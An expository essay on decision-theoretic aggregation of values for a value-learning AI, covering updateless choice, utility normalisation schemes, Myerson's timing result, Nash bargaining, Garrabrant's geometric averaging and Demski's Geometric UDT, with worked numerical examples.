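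An updateless machine chooses its whole policy by the prior. The table gives the expected utility of each policy under three sets of assumptions.

| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds equally | Both worlds, with the puppy scale multiplied by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 | 108 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 | 100 |
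| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 | 104 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 | 104 |

In the first column, making what humans value earns 100 in the rainbow world and 90 in the puppy world, for an average of 95. Updateless choice and ordinary learning then lead to the same policy. Multiplying the utilities under either hypothesis by a positive number can't change this, because the policy already earns the highest possible utility under each one.

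In the second column, people who value puppies also want them in the world where humans turn out to value rainbows, and vice versa. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, always making rainbows yields 100 in that world and another 100 for the rainbows the machine would have made in the other. The rainbow hypothesis has probability one half, so this policy has an expected value of 100. Making whatever humans value produces rainbows in only one world and puppies in only the other, and has an expected value of 95. The machine therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that humans want puppies.

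The third column changes only the exchange rate between the two hypotheses. A universe of puppies now counts for 108, and the machine always makes puppies, even if humans want rainbows. It switches to this once the factor passes 10/9, about 1.11. Raising the odds on puppies has the same effect. At the original scale, if the odds favour puppies 6 to 5, always making puppies is worth 98.2 and always making rainbows 90.9, the same ratio as 108 to 100.

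The results are all or nothing because each extra rainbow counts as much as the last. If the value of rainbows and the value of puppies each rose with the square root of the share of resources devoted to them, the machine would put about 55 percent of its resources into rainbows in both worlds, or about 46 percent with the larger puppy scale. Its choice would still not depend on what it learned, but the humans who would otherwise get nothing would get something.

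### Values that look beyond their own world

Demski argues that it is hard to rule out hypotheses on which puppies matter even in a world that isn't real, odd as this may seem. He calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a writer called Diffractor. A utility function assigns a number to the actual world, but the actual world may contain information about what the machine would have done in the other one. For example, somebody might run a detailed simulation of it. Mathematics may be enough, since it includes descriptions of both worlds. People already have values of this kind if they care about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, a set of simple rules for cells on a grid, in the abstract as well as on their screens.

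Beliefs can have the same effect. In the puppy world, a being like Omega might simulate what the machine does in the rainbow world and create or destroy real puppies accordingly. People who wanted puppies only in their own world would then have a reason to care about the machine's policy in the rainbow world.

One solution is to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. Demski rejects it because human values may well be nosy. He had suggested calling hypotheses that concern only their own world "nice neighbors", but a reader objected that such neighbours don't care if everyone around them is being tortured. Someone who opposes torture probably wouldn't want a machine to practise it even in a world where people had come to approve of it.

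In the puppy world, making rainbows instead of puppies loses 90 on the puppy hypothesis and gains 100n on the rainbow hypothesis, where n is the value of a rainbow there as a fraction of its value in the rainbow world. At the original scale, the machine therefore ignores its evidence if n is above 0.9. It makes no difference whether the puppy hypothesis also values puppies in the rainbow world. If it doesn't, and the rainbow hypothesis values rainbows equally in both worlds, always making rainbows still beats making what humans value, by 100 to 95. So a person who cares only about her own world can lose all influence there to values that extend to other worlds, though both sets of values were equally likely to be hers.

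### Is making rainbows simply correct?

A reader of Demski's post argued that if neither hypothesis distinguishes between the worlds, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The reader suggested that this result looks wrong only because people don't really have probabilities over some ideal right answer. They want to follow a good process for working out what they value, and a properly built machine would follow that process too.

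Demski answered that it depends on what the even odds represent. He agreed that the machine should make rainbows if a half-and-half mixture of puppies and rainbows best describes what people want. But he thought it should satisfy people's true values if the odds express uncertainty about which of the two they truly value. Always making rainbows would then be an avoidable catastrophe for people who love puppies, since the machine would know that they do.

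The reader asked whether this distinction disappears if both hypotheses are assumed to look beyond their own world. Demski had come close to agreeing in an earlier draft, which he posted along with his answer. He wrote there that the value of having the machine match its values to ours seems to depend on the hypotheses not being nosy. But he still held that one can know a policy is better by one's true values without knowing what those values are. He compared this to statistics, where one can look for an estimator that has good properties whatever the true frequency in the population is.

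His own remedy, in which the hypotheses bargain instead of having their utilities added up, leads here to making what humans value. That policy is better than always making rainbows on only one of the two hypotheses. People who value puppies get 90 from it and 0 from the all-rainbow policy, but people who value rainbows everywhere get 100 from it and 200 from the all-rainbow policy. The remedy guarantees a higher minimum in exchange for a lower average, much like the guarantee that the parties behind Rawls's veil wanted. Someone who accepts the averages has no reason to make that trade.

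The reader's answer also has a weak point. It relies on puppies being harder to make than rainbows, which is a fact about quantities. That fact gives 90 and 100 only if one puppy matters as much to people who love puppies as one rainbow does to people who love rainbows. At the larger puppy scale, by the same argument, the machine should make puppies.

Another reader proposed that the designers have the machine prefer that its actions match the values it observes around it, without trying to serve those values in every world. This deliberately puts the machine back in the first column of the table, and it learns as intended. But if humans do care about what happens elsewhere, the machine no longer pursues everything they value.

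Demski also remarked that in updateless decision theory, probabilities come to resemble a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about different branches of possibility. If that is right, evidence doesn't fully determine even the first factor in the weight. When an agent gives the puppy world a probability of 6/11, it may be expressing a belief or how much it cares about that world, and we can't tell which from its choices.

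### Scales taken from the options

One can also get a conversion factor from how much each party has at stake in the choice at hand, without comparing the goods directly. Suppose the paperclip maximiser and the lollipop maximiser are in world L, where lollipops are easy to make, and can jointly build one of three machines.

| Machine | Paperclips | Lollipops |
|---|---|---|
| Lollipop machine | 0 | 10 |
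| Paperclip machine | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed machine | 0.8 | 6 |

The simplest method, called relative utilitarianism, sets each party's utility to 0 at the status quo and to 1 at the best outcome it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off, then adds the utilities up. If the parties start with nothing, the mixed machine scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and each of the others scores 1. One paperclip counts for ten lollipops, because one paperclip is the most the paperclip maximiser could get.

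Variance normalisation uses all the options instead of only the best one. It divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance (their average squared distance from the mean). The options then typically differ by the same amount for everyone. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43 for paperclips and 4.11 for lollipops, so a paperclip counts for about 9.5 lollipops. Measured in lollipops, the mixed machine is worth 13.6, the lollipop machine 10 and the paperclip machine 9.5.

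Both methods prevent a party from gaining weight by announcing exaggerated utilities. If the lollipop maximiser triples its utilities, its range and standard deviation triple too, so its normalised utilities stay the same. Both methods also give extra weight to parties that are hard to benefit. Gloor values this feature of variance normalisation, because a plain sum would mostly serve value systems that are easy to satisfy. The extra weight makes it especially important to take rare chances to help a value system that is usually hard to help.

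He adds that the weights protect such value systems only if people look for those chances. If everyone picks a project that is good by the compromise's standard without checking for a better one, people will keep choosing the same popular projects. Some value systems could then lose overall, even though each project was an improvement by the agreed weights.

A more basic weakness is that the weights depend on the list of options. Suppose we add a fourth machine that makes nothing and destroys ten existing paperclips. Nobody wants it, but it raises the standard deviation for paperclips to about 4.61, while the one for lollipops is now 4.24. The weight of a paperclip falls from 9.5 lollipops to 0.92, and the lollipop machine becomes the best choice. Relative utilitarianism avoids this problem because it ignores options that would leave somebody worse off than the status quo, but its weights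 do change if someone invents a better machine for either party.

### What justifies such a scale?

Pivato describes relative utilitarianism as "effectively legislating" that everybody's status quo is morally equivalent, and that everybody's best outcome is too. He defends the rule in two ways. The first starts with an arbitrator who can compare any two possible rules for settling disputes. She prefers one rule to another if everyone always does at least as well under it and someone sometimes does better, and her preferences about random mixtures of rules are consistent. She is also indifferent about which party a rule makes dictator, meaning the party that gets all the gains in every dispute. Pivato proves that such an arbitrator will rank relative utilitarianism first.

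The last condition fixes the scale. It makes full satisfaction worth the same for everyone, including a party that would barely notice the difference and a party whose life depends on it. Anyone who thinks the second party has more at stake will reject the condition, and therefore the conversion factor.

The other defence resembles Harsanyi's argument. A society must pick one rule for an endless series of future disputes, and each person expects to be equally likely to occupy each role in each dispute. Pivato shows that, for a certain class of random disputes, everyone would then prefer the plain sum of utilities to every other rule. Among rules that don't depend on anyone's units, they would prefer relative utilitarianism. So the equal chances lead people to add utilities up, but the scale comes from the separate requirement that units shouldn't matter.

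### When to set the weights

The amount at stake for each party changes as the agents learn more, so anyone who sets the scale of the utilities from the options has to choose the moment at which to measure the stakes. According to Gloor, an updateless version of the compromise would apply variance normalisation at a hypothetical "point of precommitment", rather than to everything we now know about the position of each value system. This point might be when a person first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of updatelessness, or it might be much earlier.

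Suppose the agents in the three-machine example set their weights before they know whether they are in world L or in world P, where the numbers for paperclips and lollipops are swapped. If the two worlds are equally likely, both parties have the same amount at stake, so a paperclip counts as much as a lollipop. The best policy is then to build the lollipop machine in world L and the paperclip machine in world P, which gives each party an expected 5 units of its favourite good. If the agents instead set their weights after learning which world they are in, they build the mixed machine in either world, and each party can expect only (0.8 + 6)/2 = 3.4 units beforehand.

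Both do better by setting the weights early. But in world L, the paperclip maximiser gets nothing under the early weights and would get 0.8 under the late ones. The early weights don't compensate it for being hard to benefit, because nobody knew that when the weights were set.

Agents can be anywhere between complete ignorance of the world and certainty about it. The weights in the next table are calculated from the average of the variances in the two worlds, using the agents' probabilities for each world.

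| Agents' chance of being in world L | Lollipops that count for one paperclip | Machine they plan for world L |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | Lollipop |
| 80% | 2.0 | Lollipop |
| 95% | 4.0 | Lollipop |
| 99% | 6.9 | Mixed |
| 100% | 9.5 | Mixed |

The plan changes at about 97 percent, where a paperclip counts for five lollipops. Two agents who normalise the same way and agree about all the facts can therefore still disagree about the machine if one of them sets the weights at an earlier moment than the other. Values that are hard to benefit do better when the chosen moment is later, if the difficulty is discovered only along the way. If everyone knew about it from the start, even the earliest weights would already be adjusted for it.

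### Myerson's timing result

An evaluation is ex ante if it is made before uncertainty is resolved and ex post if it is made afterwards (Mongin and Pivato 2018). Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules for making social choices are consistent between the two. Such a rule picks one combination of utilities from the set that a group could achieve.

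Suppose a coin toss decides which of two problems the group will face. The group can apply the rule once, before the toss, to all the possible plans for both problems, or wait and apply it to whichever problem comes up. A rule is linear if both procedures give everyone the same expected utility. Myerson proved that a linear rule must be utilitarian if it never picks an outcome when another would be better for everyone. A utilitarian rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities, using the same weights in every problem.

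A fixed weighted sum passes the test because the value of a plan is half its score in world L plus half its score in world P, so the best plan makes the best choice in each world. If a paperclip is always worth one lollipop, the agents choose the lollipop machine in L and the paperclip machine in P, whether they decide before or after they learn which world they are in. If a paperclip is always worth eight lollipops, they choose the mixed machine in L and the paperclip machine in P, again at either time. The condition requires constant weights but doesn't determine their values.

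For two people, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) also showed that the rules that pass are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

An egalitarian rule, which gives both parties the same utility and as much of it as possible, fails the test. In world L, the agents could use a lottery that builds the mixed machine about 16 percent of the time and the paperclip machine otherwise, so that each party expects 0.97 units. Each party also expects 0.97 units in world P. If the agents plan before they know which world they are in, they can give each party 5 units. The rule does satisfy a weaker condition, concavity, because deciding early leaves nobody with a lower expected utility than deciding late. Myerson's second theorem assumes concavity and that removing options the group wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its choice. If the rule also never passes up a chance to benefit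 everyone, it has to be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

Variance normalisation violates both of the stronger conditions. The machine that destroys paperclips changed the choice although nobody would have built it, and learning the world changed the weights. Relative utilitarianism also depends on timing, because a paperclip counts as much as one lollipop before the agents know which world they are in and as much as ten once they know it is L. But it meets similar, weaker conditions. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives it from a weak version of linearity and three of John Nash's bargaining axioms. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives it from standard axioms and the requirement that choosing an action at random makes one neither strictly better nor strictly worse off.

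A compromise rule that is linear and wastes nothing maximises a sum of the parties' utilities with fixed weights. If two or more of those weights are positive, rescaling one party's utilities can change the outcome. The outcome is therefore unaffected by rescaling only if a single party gets all the weight. So a compromise that the parties won't want to recalculate when news arrives needs conversion factors that don't come from the options in front of them. An updateless agent's earlier preferences U′ must already contain these factors.

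The agreement between early and late choices also depends on shared probabilities. Economists usually use Leonard Savage's theory, in which each person's probabilities come from her own preferences. Mongin and Pivato report that neither of Harsanyi's two theorems extends well to this theory, and consider this a challenge to any use of them. Suppose the paperclip maximiser is 99 percent sure that the world is L, the lollipop maximiser is 99 percent sure that it is P, and both count a paperclip as one lollipop. Before they find out, the plan with the highest total expected units is to build the paperclip machine in L and the lollipop machine in P. Each expects 0.99 units from this plan and 0.1 from the opposite one. Once they learn that the world is L, the same weights favour the lollipop machine. An agent alone behind the veil avoids this problem because it has a single prior for all the values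 it might come to have, but two parties who already exist may not share one.

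## Bargaining behind the veil

Harsanyi's average needs a conversion factor for each person's utilities, and the veil of ignorance doesn't provide one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that needs no such factor, because it multiplies people's gains instead of adding their utilities. He designed it for bargaining problems, in which several parties could all benefit from an agreement but prefer different agreements.

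### Multiplying gains

Each party i has a disagreement point dᵢ, the utility it gets if there is no agreement. Of all the agreements that leave nobody below that point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ)

Suppose the three people choosing between arrangements A and B all get 0 if they don't agree. The product of their utilities is 10 × 4 × 1 = 40 for A and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for B, so the Nash solution is B, whereas Harsanyi's observer chose A. The next table shows what happens when we triple person 3's utilities.

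| | Sum, A | Sum, B | Product, A | Product, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 15 | 12 | 40 | 64 |
| Person 3's numbers tripled | 17 | 20 | 120 | 192 |

B now has the higher sum instead of A. Both products triple, so B's product is still 1.6 times A's. Multiplying any one person's utilities by a positive factor never changes this ratio, because it multiplies every product by the same factor. Adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't change the ratio either, provided we add it to her disagreement point too.

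According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Nash solution is the only one with four properties. No alternative would help someone without hurting anyone else, it treats parties in identical positions alike, it doesn't depend on the zero and unit of each party's utility scale, and it doesn't change when we remove options that the parties wouldn't have chosen. Under variance normalisation, a machine that destroys paperclips changed the compromise between the paperclip maximiser and the lollipop maximiser. Because of the last property, it could not change their Nash solution unless it also changed what they get without an agreement.

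The parties can also agree on a lottery. If they choose A with probability t and B otherwise, the product of the three people's expected utilities is 4 × (4 + 6t) × (4 − 3t), which is highest at t = 1/3. These utilities are then 6, 4 and 3, with a product of 72.

When both maximisers are in world L, where lollipops are easy to make, neither has to make a concession under the rule. Each has one unit of resources, so together they can make x paperclips and 10(2 − x) lollipops. If they measure utility from zero, the product 10x(2 − x) is highest at x = 1, where each makes what it wants. If they maximised the sum of their utilities instead, they would make only lollipops or only paperclips, depending on the exchange rate between the utilities.

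The Nash solution still depends on timing. In the three-machine example, if the parties bargain after learning which world they are in, the solution is the mixed machine. If they agree beforehand, it is the lollipop machine in world L and the paperclip machine in world P. The Nash solution therefore fails Myerson's linearity condition.

### Averaging geometrically over who one might be

Nash's rule describes bargaining between people who know who they are. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2022) gives a reason to use it behind the veil. He lists three things a chooser there might need to know: the probability of being each person, the zero of each person's utility scale, and its unit. A utilitarian, who maximises average utility, needs the probabilities and the units, while an egalitarian, who maximises the lowest utility, needs the zeros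 and the units.

Utilitarian and egalitarian rules can both go badly wrong if we get the units of utility wrong. Garrabrant imagines a Cookie Monster who gets a bazillion units of utility from each cookie, so a utilitarian gives him nearly everything. An egalitarian would devote herself to Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and can never get more than a bazillionth of a unit.

Garrabrant thinks we can make some progress on the probabilities and the zeros. The probabilities seem partly empirical to him, although he doubts that equal probabilities make sense, since some possible people may never exist. The zeros might come from a default world that everyone could at least match. He has no independent source for the units, so he looks for a rule that doesn't need them.

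His chooser maximises a geometric average. If the chance of being person i is pᵢ, and we measure each person's expected utility from her zero, this average is

G = U₁^p₁ × U₂^p₂ × … × Uₙ^pₙ

With an equal chance of being each of three people, G is the cube root of the product of their expected utilities, which is about 3.4 for A and 4 for B. Maximising G is the same as maximising the average of the logarithms of those utilities. Multiplying one person's utility by a constant adds the same amount to her logarithm under every option, so the units don't affect the ranking. The chances remain as exponents. If the chance of being person 1 were 3/5 and the chance of being each of the others were 1/5, G would be about 5.3 for A and still 4 for B.

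A weighted sum depends only on each probability multiplied by its conversion factor, whereas a geometric average uses the probabilities and ignores the scale.

### A scale on which the average and the minimum agree

Garrabrant's main argument for the geometric average is that it picks the option both utilitarians and egalitarians would choose once utilities are suitably rescaled. Such a rescaling always exists if the chooser can use lotteries and it is possible to give everyone a positive utility, and the option that is best by both rules is the Nash solution.

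The scale for the three people comes from dividing each person's utilities by what she gets from the best lottery, which is 6, 4 and 3 respectively.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 1.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Arrangement B | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A with probability 1/3, otherwise B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No option has an average above 1, so the lottery ties with A and B for best under the utilitarian's rule. Under the egalitarian's rule, it is better than both.

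The general proof works the same way. Take the option with the highest average logarithm of utility, and rescale utilities so that everyone gets exactly 1 from it. Suppose another option had an average utility of 1 + ε. Mixing a tiny share of it into the first option would raise average utility. Near 1, a number and its logarithm change at the same rate, so the average logarithm would rise too. But the average logarithm was already as high as possible, so no such option exists. This means nobody can get more than 1 unless somebody gets less, so the first option also has the highest minimum.

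In a comment, Caspar Oesterheld asked whether other outcomes could also be best by both rules. Garrabrant replied that his original claim of near-uniqueness might have been wrong, and gave an example with three people. The first can get a utility of at most 1, and the utilities b and c of the other two must satisfy b² + c² ≤ 1. If we scale the first person's utility down so far that she is always the worst off, the minimum depends only on her. The outcomes (1, 0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.8, 0.6) can then each be best by both rules, on different scales, although the Nash solution gives the second and third people about 0.71 each. The solution is unique again if we also require everybody to end up with the same utility.

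Lloyd Shapley found this connection much earlier. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley 1967), an early version of his work, he observed that people compare utilities in negotiations both to make the total as large as possible and to share it fairly. In *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), Rachmilevitch credits him with proving in 1969 that, among rules that don't depend on the units of utility, only the Nash solution meets both objectives on some scale.

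With two people, it also follows that the Nash solution lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. Rachmilevitch shows that this can fail with three. Suppose three people divide a pie, and each gets utility in proportion to his share, with the whole pie worth 10 to the first, 4 to the second and 1 to the third. The utilitarian solution gives the whole pie to the first person. The egalitarian solution gives everyone a utility of about 0.74. The Nash solution gives everyone a third of the pie, so the second person gets a utility of 1.33, more than under either of the other solutions.

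Since the scale in Garrabrant's argument comes from the Nash solution itself, the argument can't show that the scale is correct. The scale divides person 1's utilities by 6 and person 3's by 3, so person 3's units get twice the weight. In general, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each party's weight is its exponent divided by its gain. An observer who believes that the original units were comparable has no reason to adopt these weights. Garrabrant allows for such an observer, but thinks she might still prefer Nash bargaining because it is fairer.

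### Objections to the starting point

Another reader of Garrabrant's post, Charlie Steiner, questioned the veil itself. He argued that people are physical systems without utility functions, and that we choose a utility function when we model them. Two modellers may be unable to agree on what someone really wants, or on which systems count as people, and a veil of ignorance doesn't determine which model they should use. He also worried that an agent could still favour its own interests behind the veil by choosing modelling assumptions that suit them. This objection applies equally to Harsanyi's observer.

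Anthony DiGiovanni objected to describing a utilitarian as somebody who wants to satisfy everyone's goals. He doubted that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99 percent of all agents were paperclip maximisers, except perhaps as part of a bargain. Garrabrant agreed that he should have specified preference utilitarianism. In a follow-up, DiGiovanni imagined that the paperclip maximisers have no feelings and are all locked in a box. He thought one might have a reason to make paperclips for them if they had as much power as everybody else, but not if they were in the box. A chooser behind the veil is just as likely to be one of them in either case, so the exponents in Garrabrant's formula are the same.

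### Giving up independence

The geometric average violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. The chooser prefers B to A, so by independence he should prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and B. But the toss gives expected utilities of 7, 4 and 2.5, whose product is 70, higher than B's 64, so he prefers the toss. Grant and colleagues' observer made the same choice when she averaged logarithms.

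The example of a married couple shows why someone might accept this. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, but Bob may get a job in California, which he would like best. The numbers below are illustrative, and Alice and Bob don't draw lots between Atlanta and Boston.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Boston | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.6 | 8.4 | 21.8 |
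| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 9.2 | 18.4 |

California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If Bob had no chance of getting the job there, they would choose Boston. When he has an 80 percent chance, they plan to go to Atlanta if he doesn't get it, because he already does so well if he gets it, which is more likely. Independence rules out this switch from Boston to Atlanta, since their chance of going to California is the same whichever city they choose as the fallback.

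Suppose Bob doesn't get the job. If the couple bargain again as though California had never been possible, they will prefer Boston, and someone could charge them a fee to change their plan. They avoid this by being updateless and sticking to the policy that was best beforehand. Geometric averaging and updateless choice therefore support each other, but an agent needs both, so a critic of either will reject the combination.

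If Bob could compensate Alice with money, they might do better by going to Boston and having him pay her. The case for violating independence is strongest when the parties have no efficient way to make such payments.

### Hypotheses that bargain

Demski's remedy for his superintelligent machine avoids this cost. In *Geometric UDT*, the parties to the bargain are the machine's hypotheses about what humans value, here puppies and rainbows. For each hypothesis Hᵢ, let E(u | Hᵢ, π) be the expected utility of policy π if Hᵢ is true. The machine chooses the policy that maximises

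[E(u | H₁, π) − E(u | H₁, π_b)] × [E(u | H₂, π) − E(u | H₂, π_b)] × …

The disagreement point is the result of π_b, the policy of an ordinary machine that updates on what it learns. Every hypothesis is therefore guaranteed at least the expected utility it would have had if the designers had built that machine. Demski says he used Nash's solution mostly out of habit and that other bargaining solutions are worth considering.

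When people who value puppies or rainbows want them equally in both worlds, the disagreement policy is to make what humans value, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Shifting a share *s* from puppies to rainbows in either world gains the rainbow hypothesis 100*s* and loses the puppy hypothesis 90*s*. Shifting from rainbows to puppies does the reverse. No change helps both, so the highest product of their gains is zero, and the machine can do no better than the disagreement policy.

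A machine that always did the opposite of what humans value would also score 100 and 90 on the two hypotheses, so the bargain doesn't rule it out. But if people care even slightly more about their own world, making what humans value is better on both hypotheses, and no trade improves on it.

One reader pointed out that the formula as written gives a positive score to a policy that leaves both hypotheses worse off. Making nothing, for example, gives them gains of −100 and −90, whose product is +9,000. The machine must therefore consider only policies that leave no hypothesis below its disagreement point.

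### A trade between the two worlds

Trade becomes possible if each good is easier to make in the world where humans don't value it. Suppose a universe of rainbows is worth 40 in the rainbow world and 100 in the puppy world, while a universe of puppies is worth 90 in the rainbow world and 30 in the puppy world. Both worlds still count equally under each hypothesis.

| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Gains | Product |
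|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value | 40 | 30 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 140 | 0 | 100 and −30 | not allowed |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 120 | −40 and 90 | not allowed |
| Make what humans don't value | 100 | 90 | 60 and 60 | 3,600 |

The machine makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world. No mixture of the policies has a higher product. Multiplying the puppy scale by 1.2 would raise the last product to 4,320, but the machine would still choose the same policy.

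People who love rainbows may not be happy with this. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, they live in a universe of puppies, and their compensation is the rainbows that the machine would have made in a world that doesn't exist. The trade is an improvement for them only if they care enough about what would have happened there. Someone who rejects updateless choice will object to it as Armstrong objected to insurance sold too late.

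### The fair prior

At even odds, an ordinary updateless machine would also make this trade, since it is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth 70. But if the odds are 80 percent for the rainbow hypothesis, always making rainbows is worth 112 and the trade is worth 98. The ordinary machine then makes only rainbows, which are worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis. Demski's machine still makes the trade, because each value in the table assumes that one hypothesis is true and so doesn't depend on the odds.

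Demski's machine also maximises expected utility, but under a different prior. The trade would be the best policy if the machine gave the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 50 percent, or any other probability between 3/13 and 9/13 (about 23 to 69 percent). Demski calls the original odds the honest prior, and a prior that supports the bargain a fair prior.

Such a prior exists because no available policy is better than the chosen one on one hypothesis without being worse on the other. Each policy, including mixtures, can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values on the two hypotheses. The chosen point is then on the edge of the set, and a straight line can touch the set there without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weights on the two hypotheses for which the chosen point is best. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights work as probabilities. Demski cites the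 complete class theorems for the general result.

Demski therefore describes his proposal as compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and Garrabrant's as incompatible with them. But the fair prior depends on the available policies and the units of the utilities, so it isn't an estimate of how likely each hypothesis is, and the machine can find it only by solving the bargaining problem first. An agent that applied the Nash solution separately to each decision would need a new fair prior each time. Demski's machine avoids this because it chooses its whole policy at once.

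### Using the probabilities as exponents

Demski's second version raises each hypothesis's gain to the power of its honest probability, as Garrabrant does with the chances of being each person. At odds of 80 to 20, the machine no longer makes the full trade. It still makes rainbows in the puppy world, but it now uses about 23 percent of the rainbow world for rainbows. The rainbow hypothesis gets about 109 and the puppy hypothesis 69.

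The fair prior is now exactly 9/13. A machine with that prior would be indifferent between rainbows and puppies in the rainbow world, so the prior is compatible with the mixture of 23 and 77 percent, but the bargain has to select it.

The exponents make the result depend less on how the designers list the hypotheses. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses bargain over 100 cookies, and each one's gain is proportional to the number of cookies it gets. Without exponents, each gets 50. If the designers list the first hypothesis twice under different names, the product contains its gain, x, twice, and its share rises to about 67. Each copy has a probability of 1/4, so with exponents the product contains x^¼ × x^¼ = x^½, and both sides get 50 again.

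In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) had used the same weighted formula for an agent who doesn't know which moral theory is true. In one of their examples, each of two theories assigns 1 to its favourite option, 0 to the other theory's favourite and 0.7 to a third option. With the disagreement point at zero, the agent chooses the third option if her credence in either theory is between 30 and 70 percent. Multiplying the first theory's scale by 20 doesn't change her choice, but an agent who instead averages the theories' values, weighted by credence, will then choose the first theory's favourite once her credence in it exceeds about 10 percent.

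Multiplying a hypothesis's gains by 100 multiplies the score of every permitted policy by the same factor, so the ranking of policies is the same whether the gains are above or below 1. A reader of Demski's post had worried that the exponents favour improbable hypotheses when gains are below 1, because raising such a gain to a small power makes it larger.

*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines a weighted Nash solution for any number of players, which reduces to the ordinary one when the weights are equal. The best allocation is harder to find when the goods are indivisible. *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm whose guarantee gets worse as the weights become more unequal. Its formula guarantees a result within a factor of 5 of the best weighted geometric average when the weights are equal, but within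 a factor of about 10 when two agents have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An updateless machine that gives its hypotheses very different probabilities would face the same difficulty with indivisible goods.

### Opposed hypotheses

Two exactly opposite hypotheses can prevent any bargain. Suppose the designers also give some probability to the hypothesis that humans want as many bells as possible in every world, and some to the hypothesis that they want as few as possible. Whatever one hypothesis gains, the other loses, so the only permitted policies give both a gain of zero. The whole product is then zero for every permitted policy, and the machine is indifferent between no trade and the trade that was worth 60 to each of the other hypotheses.

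Exponents don't help, since zero to the power of one in a million is still zero. Demski acknowledges the problem and expects it to be common in systems built with machine learning, where the set of hypotheses may be so broad that it contains the exact negative of every utility function in it. No policy can then improve on the disagreement point for one hypothesis without harming another. Ngo's pain maximiser would raise this difficulty for anyone who tried to bargain with every set of values she might have had.

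The machine could leave out any hypothesis that can't gain from a permitted policy, and multiply the gains of the rest. This restores the trade in the example with the bells, but it doesn't help when every hypothesis has an opposite. Demski suggests that the policy may only need to be efficient for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which the designers would choose so that it very probably includes humans' true values. The designers would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and in a compromise between existing people, anyone left out could fairly object.

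### Choosing the disagreement point

The choice didn't depend on where each person's scale started under the average, but it does under the product. The next table gives the best lottery between A and B for different disagreement points. Person 2 gets 4 from both A and B, so his gain doesn't affect the choice, as long as it is positive.

| Person 1 without agreement | Person 3 without agreement | Best chance of A |
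|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% |

A person who does well without an agreement has less to gain from one and so gets better terms. If the parties couldn't use a lottery, they would switch from B to A when person 1's disagreement point passed 2. A chooser who no longer has to specify how much person 3's units count must therefore specify what person 3 would get without an agreement, and can favour her just as much by raising that number.

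When real people negotiate, there is a fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, though it may be hard to determine. Sometimes there is also an obvious default. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026), which assigns agents to options, uses the expected utility that each agent would get from a random assignment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no such fact for them. They list several candidates for the outcome if bargaining fails, including the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery that lets a theory dictate the choice with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value.

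Demski's disagreement point is more definite, since the designers can work out what a machine that updates would do. The corresponding choice for an agent that already knows its values would be to pursue them. Scott Alexander's king would then start with the comfort he gets by oppressing people, and would have to stop only if his subjects could offer him something better in return. If he started from a position where everybody had nothing, the same formula could require him to give up most of what he has. Gauthier's condition that nobody may bargain with what they gained by making others worse off would put him somewhere in between. The king already knows which starting point he would prefer, but he and his subjects would have to agree on one before they could apply the formula.
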